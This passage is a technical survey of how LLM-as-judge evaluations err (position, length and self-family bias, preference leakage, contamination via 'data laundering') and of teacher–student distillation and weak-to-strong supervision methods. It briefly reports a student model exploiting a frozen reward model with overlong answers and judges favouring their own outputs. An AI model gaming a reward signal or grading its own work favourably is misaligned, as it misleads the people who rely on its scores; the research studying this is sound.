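$$W_{\text{obs}} = \tfrac12 + (2a-1)\left(W-\tfrac12\right).$$

When a judge is 75 percent accurate, every lead shrinks by half, so a true win rate of 30 percent becomes 40, and 48 becomes 49. On average, these errors don't change which model is ahead, but they make it easier to claim parity. Detecting a lead half as large takes about four times as many prompts. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) reports errors of this milder kind. Rerunning a judge on the same answers changed some individual verdicts, but the same model won overall in all ten runs.

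Errors that favor one model are more dangerous. Suppose the student's answer is really better on only 45 percent of prompts. The judge recognizes 90 percent of the student's wins but only 70 percent of the teacher's, so the student's observed win rate is

$$0.45\times 0.90 + 0.55\times 0.30 = 0.57.$$

The student now appears to be ahead, even though this judge is right 79 percent of the time, more often than the unbiased judge. Adding prompts would narrow the confidence interval but would not correct the error caused by the judge's bias.

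A developer who knows the two recognition rates can undo the error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula from medical screening:

$$W = \frac{W_{\text{obs}}+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

Here q₁ is the share of the student's wins that the judge recognizes, and q₀ is the share of the teacher's wins that it recognizes. With q₁ = 0.90 and q₀ = 0.70, the formula converts 57 percent back to 45 percent. Estimating these rates requires human labels, and the confidence interval has to include the uncertainty in the estimates. In one of the team's examples with these rates, an interval ten percentage points wide requires about 200 human labels, even with unlimited verdicts from the judge.

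The formula is also unreliable when the judge can barely tell right answers from wrong ones, because the denominator is then close to zero. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judges mark answers to biology questions from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the judges put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates increased the false deficit to 33.0 and 21.8 points. The best method, which used separate human labels for each model, put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 13 to 15 points. One of the two judges was a newer Gemma model, so favoritism toward its own family can't explain the reversal.

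### Longer answers

AlpacaEval uses a GPT-4 judge to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) tested how much length affects the result by asking the baseline model to write more or less. Its win rate against its own ordinary answers was 64.3 percent when they asked for as much detail as possible and 22.9 percent when they asked for concise answers.

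Their correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts, with one term for the model, one for the instruction and one for the difference in length:

$$P(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(\text{model} + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta\text{length}}{\text{sd}(\Delta\text{length})} + \text{instruction}\right).$$

The tanh function limits the influence of very large differences. Setting the length term to zero gives an estimate of the win rate at equal length. For instance, if the model and instruction terms add up to −0.2 and length contributes 0.6, the correction lowers the win rate from 60 percent to 45 percent.

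After the correction, the baseline model's win rate ranged only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent. The benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although Arena visitors may also prefer long answers. Some of the remaining penalty for brevity may be deserved, since concise answers can omit useful information. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method also needs both long and short answers from each model. If a student always writes more than its teacher, the regression can't separate the judge's preference for the student's answers from a preference for length.

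### The order of the answers

In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), judges from four families of open models compared the families' answers to 194 prompts, seeing every pair in both orders. Swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4 percent of pairs. Random inconsistency can't explain a rate that high. If a judge picks the answer it prefers with probability p each time, its two verdicts conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50 percent. The Gemma 2 judge reversed itself on 78.8 percent of pairs, about as often as a judge that ignored the content and picked the first answer 88 percent of the time.

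These models date from 2024, but the problem persists in some newer ones. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found reversal rates from 24 to 53 percent among four judges. In an audit of 21 judges, *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the two positions almost equally often, while the much smaller Qwen 3 8B was 19 points away from an even split. The favored position also varies. Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favored the second answer in the *BayesJudge* (2026) tests.

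Judging every pair in both orders, and counting a tie when the verdict changes with the order, keeps position from favoring either model. But each of these reversals gives both models half a win, even if one answer was better. Frequent reversals therefore pull the win rate toward 50 percent, as random errors do.

### Judges that favor their own family

A judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better. Awuni and colleagues' Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 16 points more support than it gave the other families' answers, but the other judges also favored Qwen's answers. A fairer test compares different judges on the same answers. Qwen's answers got 62.0 percent support from the Qwen judge and 54.4 percent from the others, a difference of 7.6 points. Awuni and colleagues found such a difference in all four families, ranging from 3.4 to 8.4 points, and it didn't shrink when they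 accounted for human judgments of quality.

Familiarity may partly explain the family effect. On average, the judges gave tokens in their own family's text about twice the probability they gave tokens in other text. Accounting for this difference reduced the estimated family effect by 61 percent, but that doesn't prove familiarity causes the effect.

Judges can favor their own answers even when the criteria are precise. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had judges decide whether answers met requirements that a program can check, such as containing no commas. Some judges were over 50 percent more likely to wrongly pass a failing answer when it was their own. On a medical test with more subjective criteria, self-preference shifted scores by up to ten points.

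*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026), however, reports no measurable preference among judges for models from their own family. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten models judged selections from a shared list of story constraints, which have no writing style, and self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know who had made each selection. Much of the bias in ordinary text may therefore come from style. That would also explain why, in the medical comparisons in *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), hiding the models' names removed only about 8 percent of the bias.

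### Preference leakage

A student trained on a teacher's answers picks up some of the teacher's style, so a judge that rates the teacher's writing highly may favor the student too. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this effect in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and fine-tuned a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers. The three teachers then judged comparisons between the students.

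The preference leakage score compares the win rate a judge gives its own student with the average win rate that the two teachers give that student. If each teacher gives its own student 60 percent and the other teacher's student 40 percent, each student averages 50 percent, and the score is 20 percent because 60 is 20 percent above 50. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6 percent with Mistral 7B students and 27.9 percent with Qwen 2.5 14B students. For Llama and Gemini, it was 16.4 and 21.9 percent. For GPT-4o and Llama, it was close to zero, perhaps because the two rate similar answers highly.

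The effect weakened as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the training answers:

| Relation of the answer-writing model to the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

Training on the teachers' preference labels with DPO gave a leakage score of only 5.2 percent, so in this experiment there was much less leakage when teachers labeled answers than when they wrote them. The judges were no better than chance at recognizing their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained for the purpose identified which of three students had written an answer 82.4 percent of the time. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent.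 Leakage was lowest on math questions, where style matters least.

The score shows that each judge favors its own student, but not which judge is closer to human opinion. The main experiments also compared students only with one another. When a student is compared directly with its teacher, both write in the style the judge favors, so the bias may partly cancel or even favor the teacher. The share of the gap closed is more vulnerable to this bias, because the untrained baseline lacks that style. Suppose an unbiased judge would score the baseline 40, the student 50 and the teacher 60, so the student has closed half the gap. If the style adds ten points to the student's and teacher's scores, the share rises to 67 percent.

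### How much a weak judge can save

A judge that is weaker than the models it grades can rank them backward. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and grades other models against its own answers. Model A gets those 80 right and ten more, and model B gets those 80 right and 15 more. The judge agrees with A on 90 questions, including the ten that both get wrong, but with B on only 85. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that this reversal always happens on yes-or-no questions if the models get right everything the judge gets right, and more. A student that has become more accurate than its teacher could lose points this way if the teacher is the judge.

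Human labels can remove the bias. A developer has the judge score thousands of answers and has people label a random few hundred of them. The developer then subtracts the judge's score from the human score for each labeled answer, averages the differences, and adds the result to the judge's overall average. If the judge passes 80 percent of all the answers, and people pass six percentage points more than the judge in the labeled sample, the estimate is 86 percent. A refined version of this method gives the judge's scores less weight when they correlate poorly with the human ones.

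Dorner and colleagues asked how many human labels this can save. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the true ones, a developer still needs at least a fraction 1 − ρ² of the labels that would give the same precision without a judge. Their main theorem is

$$\tfrac12 \le \text{judge's agreement with the truth} \le \text{model's true score} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \rho^2 \le \tfrac12.$$

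Under these conditions, the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed, however many verdicts it supplies. The proof assumes that both scores are either 0 or 1, that the labeled answers are a random sample, that the estimate is unbiased, and that the method doesn't model how the scores depend on the prompt.

The reason is that such a judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are failures to find. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of questions correctly and the judge is right 90 percent of the time. A judge that passed every answer would also be right 90 percent of the time, but it would provide no information. At best, the judge catches every failure and wrongly flags an equal number of good answers, so half its flags are false alarms. Then ρ² is 0.44, and a job that would need 1,000 human labels without the judge needs 556 with it. If the judge instead misses half the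 failures and raises one false alarm for each failure it misses, the job needs 802 labels.

The theorem doesn't directly cover a student that wins about half its comparisons with its teacher, because a 75 percent accurate judge is right more often than the student wins, but the formula for ρ still applies. At a true win rate of 50 percent, an unbiased judge with 75 percent accuracy saves at most a quarter of the labels, and it would need about 85 percent accuracy to save half. In Dorner and colleagues' tests with GPT-4 judging pairs of chatbot answers, the saving never reached half. On the multiple-choice test MMLU, with judges that marked answers right or wrong, the saving exceeded half only when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

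A judge can save more when checking an answer is easier than producing it. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit on this saving rises from a factor of two to four.

### When the test has leaked through the teacher

Scoring against an answer key removes the need for a judge, but the teacher may still have been trained on the test. In *Data Laundering*, Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024) trained a teacher on the test questions and answers of GPQA, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions. They then distilled it into a student using MedMCQA, a separate set of medical exam questions. The student learned from both the correct MedMCQA answers and the teacher's scores for each option, and was never trained on a GPQA question.

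The student was a two-layer BERT model, small even for 2018, when BERT appeared. Trained on MedMCQA without the teacher, it scored 25.8 percent on GPQA, about the same as guessing. With the teacher, it averaged 73.9 percent and reached about 75 percent in one setting, compared with 50.6 percent for GPT-4o and 77.3 percent for OpenAI's o1. A network this small can't reason through graduate-level science, so the score reflects leaked answers. When the researchers replaced the medical questions with English reading-comprehension questions, the student still scored 69.2 percent.

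The contaminated teacher scored 95.5 percent. By the usual formula, the student closed 69 percent of the gap to its teacher without learning any science. Searching the student's training data for test questions would find none. A developer could accidentally cause the same problem by distilling a teacher without knowing what it was trained on.

The experiment was deliberately extreme, and the effect varied widely. A two-layer student learned less from a 12-layer BERT teacher, scoring 59.4 percent, and a student based on Llama 3.2 3B scored only 39.4 percent. All the students had access to the teacher's numerical scores for each option. Developers who train only on a teacher's text might see much less leakage, but Mansurov and colleagues didn't test this.

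### What the remedies leave unresolved

The most direct remedy is to have people label a random sample of each model's answers. But people have biases too. AlpacaEval originally left length uncorrected because its human annotators also preferred longer answers. Careful annotators also disagree with each other, as they do when labeling training data. And when the judge is weak, human labeling remains expensive because of Dorner and colleagues' limit.

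Using several judges unrelated to the teacher reduces favoritism, and Pombal and colleagues found that a panel from five families showed less self-preference than its members did individually. But such judges still make many of the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared nine models from seven families with the majority view of 100 people on whether one sentence follows from another. The judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.39, so by the same arithmetic as for ensembles of reward models, the panel was equivalent to only about 2.2 independent votes. It was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member 71.8 percent. On a second dataset, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9 percent of the time. Adding more models from the same families helps little. In *SynthAVE* (2026),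 21 judge configurations provided about 2.6 independent votes, with errors correlating at 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them.

Tasks with checkable answers avoid these problems if a program does the checking. They reveal little about tone, helpfulness or judgment, though, and a student may match its teacher at math but not at giving advice. Contamination also affects these tasks most directly, because their fixed answers can leak into the training data.

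Prompts written after the teacher's training ended avoid contamination. The developer has to test both models again on them, since the new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones. New prompts don't correct for a biased judge, because the student uses the teacher's style on every question. They also don't stay unseen for long. Mansurov and colleagues cite a review in which about 42 percent of the papers examined had exposed test data to models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

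## What happens when a reward model is trained to prefer the teacher's answers?

When a teacher model is much stronger than its student, developers can label preferences without reading the answers. They have both models answer the same prompt and record the teacher's answer as the preferred one. The label is wrong whenever the student's answer is better, so this shortcut relies on the teacher usually doing better.

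### Pairs without an annotator

*PLaD* (2024) is an early example. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher and a student on half of a dataset and had both answer the prompts in the other half. They then trained the student to give the teacher's answer a higher probability than its own. The simpler of their two losses is

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\; \beta - \log P(y_T\mid x) + \log P(y_S\mid x)\big),$$

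where y_T is the teacher's answer, y_S is the student's, and β is a margin. The student's own log-probability plays the part of the reward model's score.

The teacher was Llama 2 13B and the student was the 7B version. Each model's win rate was the share of its answers that a small reward model preferred to the reference answers in the dataset. On Reddit summaries, the student's win rate rose from 33.4 to 40.5 percent, which closed 59 percent of the gap to the teacher's 45.3. On HH-RLHF's helpfulness prompts, the student reached 27.74 percent, slightly above the teacher's 26.96.

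That second result is weak evidence that the student overtook its teacher. Both models lost to the reference answers almost three times in four, and the student's win rate had started at 25.63 percent, already close to the teacher's. The student's final lead is only about half the margin of error, which is roughly 1.5 points with about 6,600 test prompts if the two win rates are independent. The labels were also poor, as the reward model preferred the teacher's answer in only 54 percent of the dialogue pairs, compared with 65 percent for summaries. The researchers acknowledge that the teacher may stop being better as the student improves, which could limit how good the student gets.

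Even so, relabeling the pairs with the reward model helped only slightly. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, took the shortcut further by using two small models to train a larger one. They always labeled the answer from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model as better than the answer from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and GPT-4o agreed with 80.5 percent of these labels. DPO on the pairs raised an 8-billion-parameter student's average on 11 tests from 57.2 to 63.4, while the model that wrote the preferred answers averaged 57.5. A dataset with answers from much stronger models and labels from GPT-4o gave an average of 63.0.

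A student can therefore go far past the answers it learned to prefer. In an artificial test, Geng and colleagues started with a Llama model that wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. Fine-tuning it on answers with three headings lowered the average to 4.4. Training it to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two taught it to add headings but not how many to use, so the average rose to 81.1 and the model turned nearly every word into a heading.

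The direction includes any difference between the two sources. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes combining pairs labeled by model size with pairs labeled by GPT because they improved different skills. In a fifth of the unfiltered pairs labeled by size, the winning answer was at least 564 tokens longer than the losing one. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that such pairs can also pass on a habit of agreeing with the user, even when the prompts are neutral. The gains also vary. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026), three datasets that each paired answers from one strong model and one weak model raised a small Qwen model's average score by 0.2, 0.2 and 1.3 points, while a mixed preference dataset raised it by 3.2.

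### Ranking correct answers above wrong ones

Developers can make the labels more reliable on questions with definite answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distill Not Only Data but Also Rewards*, had the teacher answer each question many times. If more than 70 percent of its low-temperature attempts gave the same final answer, they treated that answer as correct. They then fine-tuned the student on the teacher's correct answers, sampled 30 answers per question from it, and marked each one right or wrong.

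Their reward model learns to rank a correct teacher answer above a correct student answer, and a correct student answer above a wrong one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}} = -\log\sigma\big(r(y_T^{+})-r(y_S^{+})\big) - \log\sigma\big(r(y_S^{+})-r(y_S^{-})\big).$$

The plus and minus signs mark correct and wrong answers. The researchers ranked the teacher's correct answers above the student's correct answers because a student sometimes reaches the right result through faulty reasoning. A second loss term trains the reward model to give correct answers positive scores and wrong ones negative scores. During reinforcement learning, a response that disagrees with the teacher's majority answer can't score above zero, and one with no final answer scores −5.

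The table shows accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter Llama student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher.

| | GSM8K (school math) | GSM-Plus (altered GSM8K questions) | MMLU-Pro (professional knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 81.0 | 68.2 | 39.9 |
| Student, plain fine-tuning | 79.8 | 62.9 | 31.8 |
| Student, full method | 83.0 | 64.2 | 40.0 |

The student scored two points higher than its teacher on GSM8K and matched it on MMLU-Pro, but it was still four points behind on the altered questions. With a 70-billion-parameter teacher, the student scored 82.6 on GSM8K, far below the teacher's 93.2.

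The majority vote probably explains much of the success against the smaller teacher. An answer that a model gives repeatedly is more likely to be right than a single attempt, so the labels can be more accurate than the teacher usually is. In the GSM8K experiment with the smaller teacher, training the reward model to rank the teacher's correct answers above the student's taught it to recognize who wrote an answer much better than whether the answer was right. It scored 0.94 at telling correct teacher answers from correct student answers, but only 0.68 at telling the student's correct answers from its wrong ones.

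### Generative Adversarial Distillation

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained a reward model on nothing except who wrote the answer. Their method, developed at Microsoft Research, is called Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD). It needs only the teacher's text, so it works with commercial models that don't reveal their probabilities. The student is the generator G, and the reward model is a discriminator D that tries to score the teacher's answer above the student's. They play a minimax game, in which one side tries to raise a quantity that the other tries to lower:

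$$\max_G \min_D \;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_T)}\big[-\log\sigma\big(D(y_T)-D(G(x))\big)\big].$$

The quantity in brackets is the Bradley–Terry loss with the teacher's answer as the winner. The discriminator lowers this loss by scoring the teacher's answer further above the student's, and the student raises it by writing answers that the discriminator scores higher.

The discriminator starts as a copy of the student with a scalar head. Training begins with one warmup pass through the data, in which the student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers and the discriminator learns to distinguish the two models' answers. Two adversarial passes follow. At each step, the student writes eight answers to each prompt, the discriminator scores them, and GRPO makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The discriminator then trains on eight new pairs per prompt, each containing one of those student answers and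 the same teacher answer.

The student and the discriminator have to be fairly evenly matched. Without the discriminator's warmup, the 7-billion-parameter student's score on the main test fell from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below plain fine-tuning. A discriminator larger than the student didn't help either.

Updating the discriminator prevents the overoptimization that is common with frozen reward models. When Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator in advance and then froze it, the student was exploiting it after about 300 steps, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. With regular updates, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. The student's overlong answers enter the discriminator's training data as losing answers, so length stops raising the reward. This resembles collecting fresh comparisons in every round of RLHF, except that people don't have to label them.

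### The results

The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and it answered about 200,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The students were three Qwen 2.5 models and two Llama models. For the tests, GPT-4o wrote a reference answer to each prompt and then marked the reference and the model's answer out of ten. The reported score is the model's mark as a percentage of the two marks combined, so 50 means parity with GPT-4o's reference, not with the teacher. These are the scores on 500 held-out LMSYS prompts, where the teacher scored 51.7:

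| Student | Before training | Plain fine-tuning | GAD | Share of the gap closed by GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 0.70 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 1.24 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 0.71 |

GAD beat plain fine-tuning for every student here and on three other prompt sets, Dolly, SelfInst and Vicuna. Plain fine-tuning made all three Qwen models slightly worse on Dolly, while GAD improved them. Human annotators compared three GAD students with the same models before training and after plain fine-tuning. In almost all of these comparisons, they preferred the GAD student more than half the time and the alternative less than 30 percent of the time.

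Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, repeated the comparison at Meta with two of the students and three judges. GAD's average across the four sets of prompts was higher than plain fine-tuning's for all six student-judge pairs, by 0.1 to 2.4 points. Their version of GAD fills half of each discriminator batch with older student answers so that the discriminator can still detect earlier mistakes. This added another 1.0 to 2.0 points.

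### Did the student match GPT-5-Chat?

Ye and colleagues describe the 14-billion-parameter student as comparable to its teacher, GPT-5-Chat. It and the 7-billion-parameter model both gained 2.1 points, but the larger model closed a greater share of its gap to the teacher (1.24 versus 0.70) because it started closer, only 1.7 points behind. If GPT-4o gave its own reference answer 8 out of 10, that initial gap would be about half a mark, and the trained student's lead over the teacher would be about a seventh of a mark.

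The other tests separate the models even less. On Vicuna's 80 questions, the student, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, scored 50.0 before any training, while GPT-5-Chat scored 49.9. GAD raised the student's score to 51.6, but the formula for the share of the gap closed gives −16 because the initial gap was negative. Since the student already matched GPT-5-Chat before training, this test can't show that training produced parity.

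Ye and colleagues report no standard errors. If each LMSYS average had a standard error of 0.3 points, the 95 percent interval for the share of 1.24 would run from about 0.7 to 1.8. They also saved a checkpoint every 50 steps and chose the one with the highest GPT-4o score among those whose answers weren't too long. Picking the best of several noisy scores inflates the result. Among ten equally good checkpoints whose scores varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.3, the highest score would be 0.46 points too high on average, which is more than the student's 0.4-point lead over the teacher. The comparison with plain fine-tuning is less affected by this problem because the team selected those checkpoints in the same way.

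Longer answers may also have helped the student. On the LMSYS prompts, the 14-billion-parameter student averaged 439 tokens per answer after GAD, compared with 322 before training and 329 for the teacher. GPT-4o was instructed to consider the "level of detail". The human evaluation can't show whether length helped, because the annotators never compared a student with GPT-5-Chat.

The remaining result is smaller but still useful. A developer who has only a teacher's text can get more from it with GAD than with plain fine-tuning, though GAD takes more computation because the student has to write eight answers to every prompt. By GPT-4o's scores, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen student trained with GAD nearly matched the 7-billion-parameter one trained with plain fine-tuning.

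### Why the score measures likeness

Suppose the teacher writes answers i and j with probabilities τ_i and τ_j, and the student writes them with probabilities q_i and q_j. A training pair containing both answers has i as the winner with a frequency proportional to τ_i q_j, and j as the winner with a frequency proportional to τ_j q_i. The Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the score difference equals the logarithm of those odds:

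$$D(i)-D(j) = \log(\tau_i q_j)-\log(\tau_j q_i).$$

Collecting the terms for each answer gives the result that Ma and colleagues prove: the ideal discriminator's score is log(τ/q), plus a constant for each prompt. It depends on how much more often the teacher writes an answer than the student does, and quality doesn't enter into it. Here is what happens if the student is already better than its teacher:

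| Answer | Teacher writes it | Student writes it | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 20% | 10% | 0.69 |
| Good | 75% | 40% | 0.63 |
| Excellent | 5% | 50% | −2.30 |

The excellent answer gets the lowest score because it is recognizably the student's, and the flawed one gets the highest. Training on these scores would make the student worse. Up to a constant, the average score over the student's answers is the negative reverse KL divergence from the teacher, so the student maximizes it by copying the teacher. All answers then score the same, and the student can learn nothing more from the scores.

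A GAD student can still surpass its teacher, although the reward isn't designed to make this happen. A student that minimizes reverse KL may concentrate on the teacher's typical good answers and drop the occasional bad ones. A real discriminator is also imperfect, so the student can go further than the teacher on something the judge happens to like, such as detail. Real students are also far from exact copies of their teachers. In Ma and colleagues' main GAD run, the discriminator identified the teacher's answer 89 percent of the time on average.

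Geng and colleagues' student could go far beyond the winning answers in its training pairs because those pairs never changed. In GAD, if a student began writing 81 headings where the teacher writes three, its answers would soon be labeled as losers for having too many. The updates that stop the student from exploiting the discriminator also pull it back toward the teacher when it improves on the teacher's answers.

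Similarity to the teacher's answers is an especially poor guide to correctness in mathematics, where a correct solution may look nothing like the teacher's. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-5.2-chat as the teacher. Without extended reasoning, the student solved 24.2 percent of problems from the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and the teacher solved 80.8 percent. GAD raised the student's score to 27.5 percent, closing 6 percent of the gap. Having the teacher grade each of the student's answers raised it to 62.5 percent, closing 68 percent. Hong and colleagues suggest that GAD's discriminator could tell the two models apart so easily that it gave all the student's attempts similar scores. In a separate check on the same competition's problems, an open Qwen teacher assigned the correct answer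 a higher average log-probability per token than an incorrect one only 35 percent of the time, which is worse than chance.

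## How is the gap measured when the teacher is weaker than the student?

Most of the teachers in the previous section were stronger than their students. When the teacher is weaker, the student should outperform it rather than match it. Researchers study this case because people may eventually have to supervise AI systems that understand a task better than they do. In the experiments, a small model stands in for the human supervisors.

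### Three models and one ratio

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the usual method at OpenAI. For reward modeling, it requires three models. The weak teacher is a small reward model trained on correct preference labels. It labels a fresh set of pairs, and a larger model, the strong student, learns from those labels alone. The third model, the strong ceiling, is the same size as the student but learns from correct labels. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is the share of the gap closed, with the weak teacher as the baseline and the strong ceiling as the reference:

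$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student}-\text{weak teacher}}{\text{strong ceiling}-\text{weak teacher}}.$$

If the teacher is right on 60 percent of test pairs, the student on 66 percent and the ceiling on 70 percent, the PGR is 6/10, or 0.6.

The PGR formula gives the student credit for what it could already do before training. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) measures improvement from the untrained student's score instead, which can give a very different result. In its tests on multiple-choice knowledge questions, a 1-billion-parameter teacher scored 43.1 percent. A 13-billion-parameter student scored 73.8 percent before training, 74.7 percent after training on a random selection of the teacher's labels, and 81.2 percent after training on correct labels. The PGR for the teacher's labels is 0.83, but the student's PGR would have been 0.81 without any training. Measured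 from the untrained student's score, the teacher's labels recovered only 12 percent of the possible improvement.

They then trained a small network to estimate, from the teacher's internal representations, which of its labels were correct. Using only the labels rated most likely to be correct raised the student to 80.9 percent, or 96 percent of the possible improvement. Training this network requires some correct labels, though these can come from a different test of the same kind. The choice of baseline matters less for reward models because their new final layer starts out giving random scores.

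### How a student can exceed its labeler

A student's training loss is lowest when it predicts exactly the same preferences as the teacher that labeled its data, including any mistakes, so it's not obvious why the student should ever beat the teacher.

Suppose the test in the first example has 100 pairs and the teacher gets 60 right. The student gets 66 right by correcting 15 of the teacher's 40 mistakes and missing 9 of the pairs the teacher got right. The two then agree on 76 pairs, 51 that both get right and 25 that both get wrong. A student that was always right would agree with the teacher on only 60, so agreement above the teacher's accuracy means that the student shares some of the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues often saw agreement this high with plain training on weak labels.

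Whether the student copies an error depends partly on how easy the error is to learn. If the teacher's errors follow no pattern, the student can reproduce them only by memorizing individual pairs, and with enough data the errors largely cancel out. But if the teacher always prefers the longer answer, the student can learn that rule from the labels as easily as any other. The student may also have learned a good deal about answer quality during pretraining, in which case the labels only have to indicate which parts of that knowledge to use.

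*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) makes part of this precise for students that learn a linear function by minimizing squared error. In the simplest version, the student's error is the error it would have with perfect labels plus whatever part of the teacher's error it can represent. Suppose the teacher's squared error is 5, with 4 from one kind of mistake and 1 from another, and a student with perfect labels would still have an error of 2. If the student can represent only the smaller mistake, its error is 2 + 1 = 3, which is lower than the teacher's. If it can represent only the larger one, its error is 2 + 4 = 6. The teacher is equally accurate in both cases, so its accuracy doesn't determine how useful its labels are.

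Developers cannot always tell without correct labels whether training on a teacher's labels will reduce the student's error. Li and Cai construct two situations in which every teacher and student makes the same predictions in both, but training on a given teacher's labels reduces the error in one and increases it in the other. The situations differ only in which labels are correct, so developers cannot distinguish them using unlabeled data.

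Training for longer can make the student copy more of the teacher's errors. Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell well before the end of its first pass through the training data. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) reports a similar pattern in a mathematical analysis of small networks. With plentiful data, the student first corrected its teacher's labels, but too much training could undo the improvement. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to fit them.

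Developers can also give more weight to labels the teacher is confident about. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026), each label gets a weight of 2P − 1, where P is the probability the teacher gives its preferred answer. A probability of 0.95 gives a weight of 0.9, and 0.55 gives 0.1. The researchers trained a 125-million-parameter teacher on 30 percent of the human labels in HH-RLHF and had it label the rest. A 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on these weighted labels did better than one trained on human labels, according to a separate reward model. The result comes from single training runs. The human labels were also unweighted, so some of the gain may come from giving less weight to close pairs, which people might have identified equally well.

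### The first results

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, whose training compute differed by up to seven orders of magnitude. On 22 language classification tasks, the largest students often had a performance gap recovered (PGR) above 0.5. Adding a loss term that reinforced the student's own confident predictions helped most when the size difference between teacher and student was greatest. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

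Results were much worse for reward modeling. On the comparisons that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, the PGR was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2. Training a chain of increasingly large models, each labeling data for the next, helped with chess puzzles but not with reward modeling.

First training the student to predict the text of all the completions, good and bad, without preference labels raised the PGR by 0.1 to 0.2, even though the ceiling model received the same extra training. Stopping at peak accuracy as well brought the PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4, but finding that peak requires the correct labels that the method is supposed to do without. Some of the completions came from people or stronger models, so the extra text may have given the student information that its teacher lacked.

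The researchers concluded that plain RLHF would probably scale poorly to AI systems more capable than people. They couldn't explain why reward modeling was so much harder than the language tasks.

### Nine agents and a PGR of 0.97

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents try to find better methods. The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base. The team chose these models partly because their performance differed greatly, which keeps the denominator of the PGR from being tiny. The training pairs came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. The test combined held-out pairs from those datasets with pairs from RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

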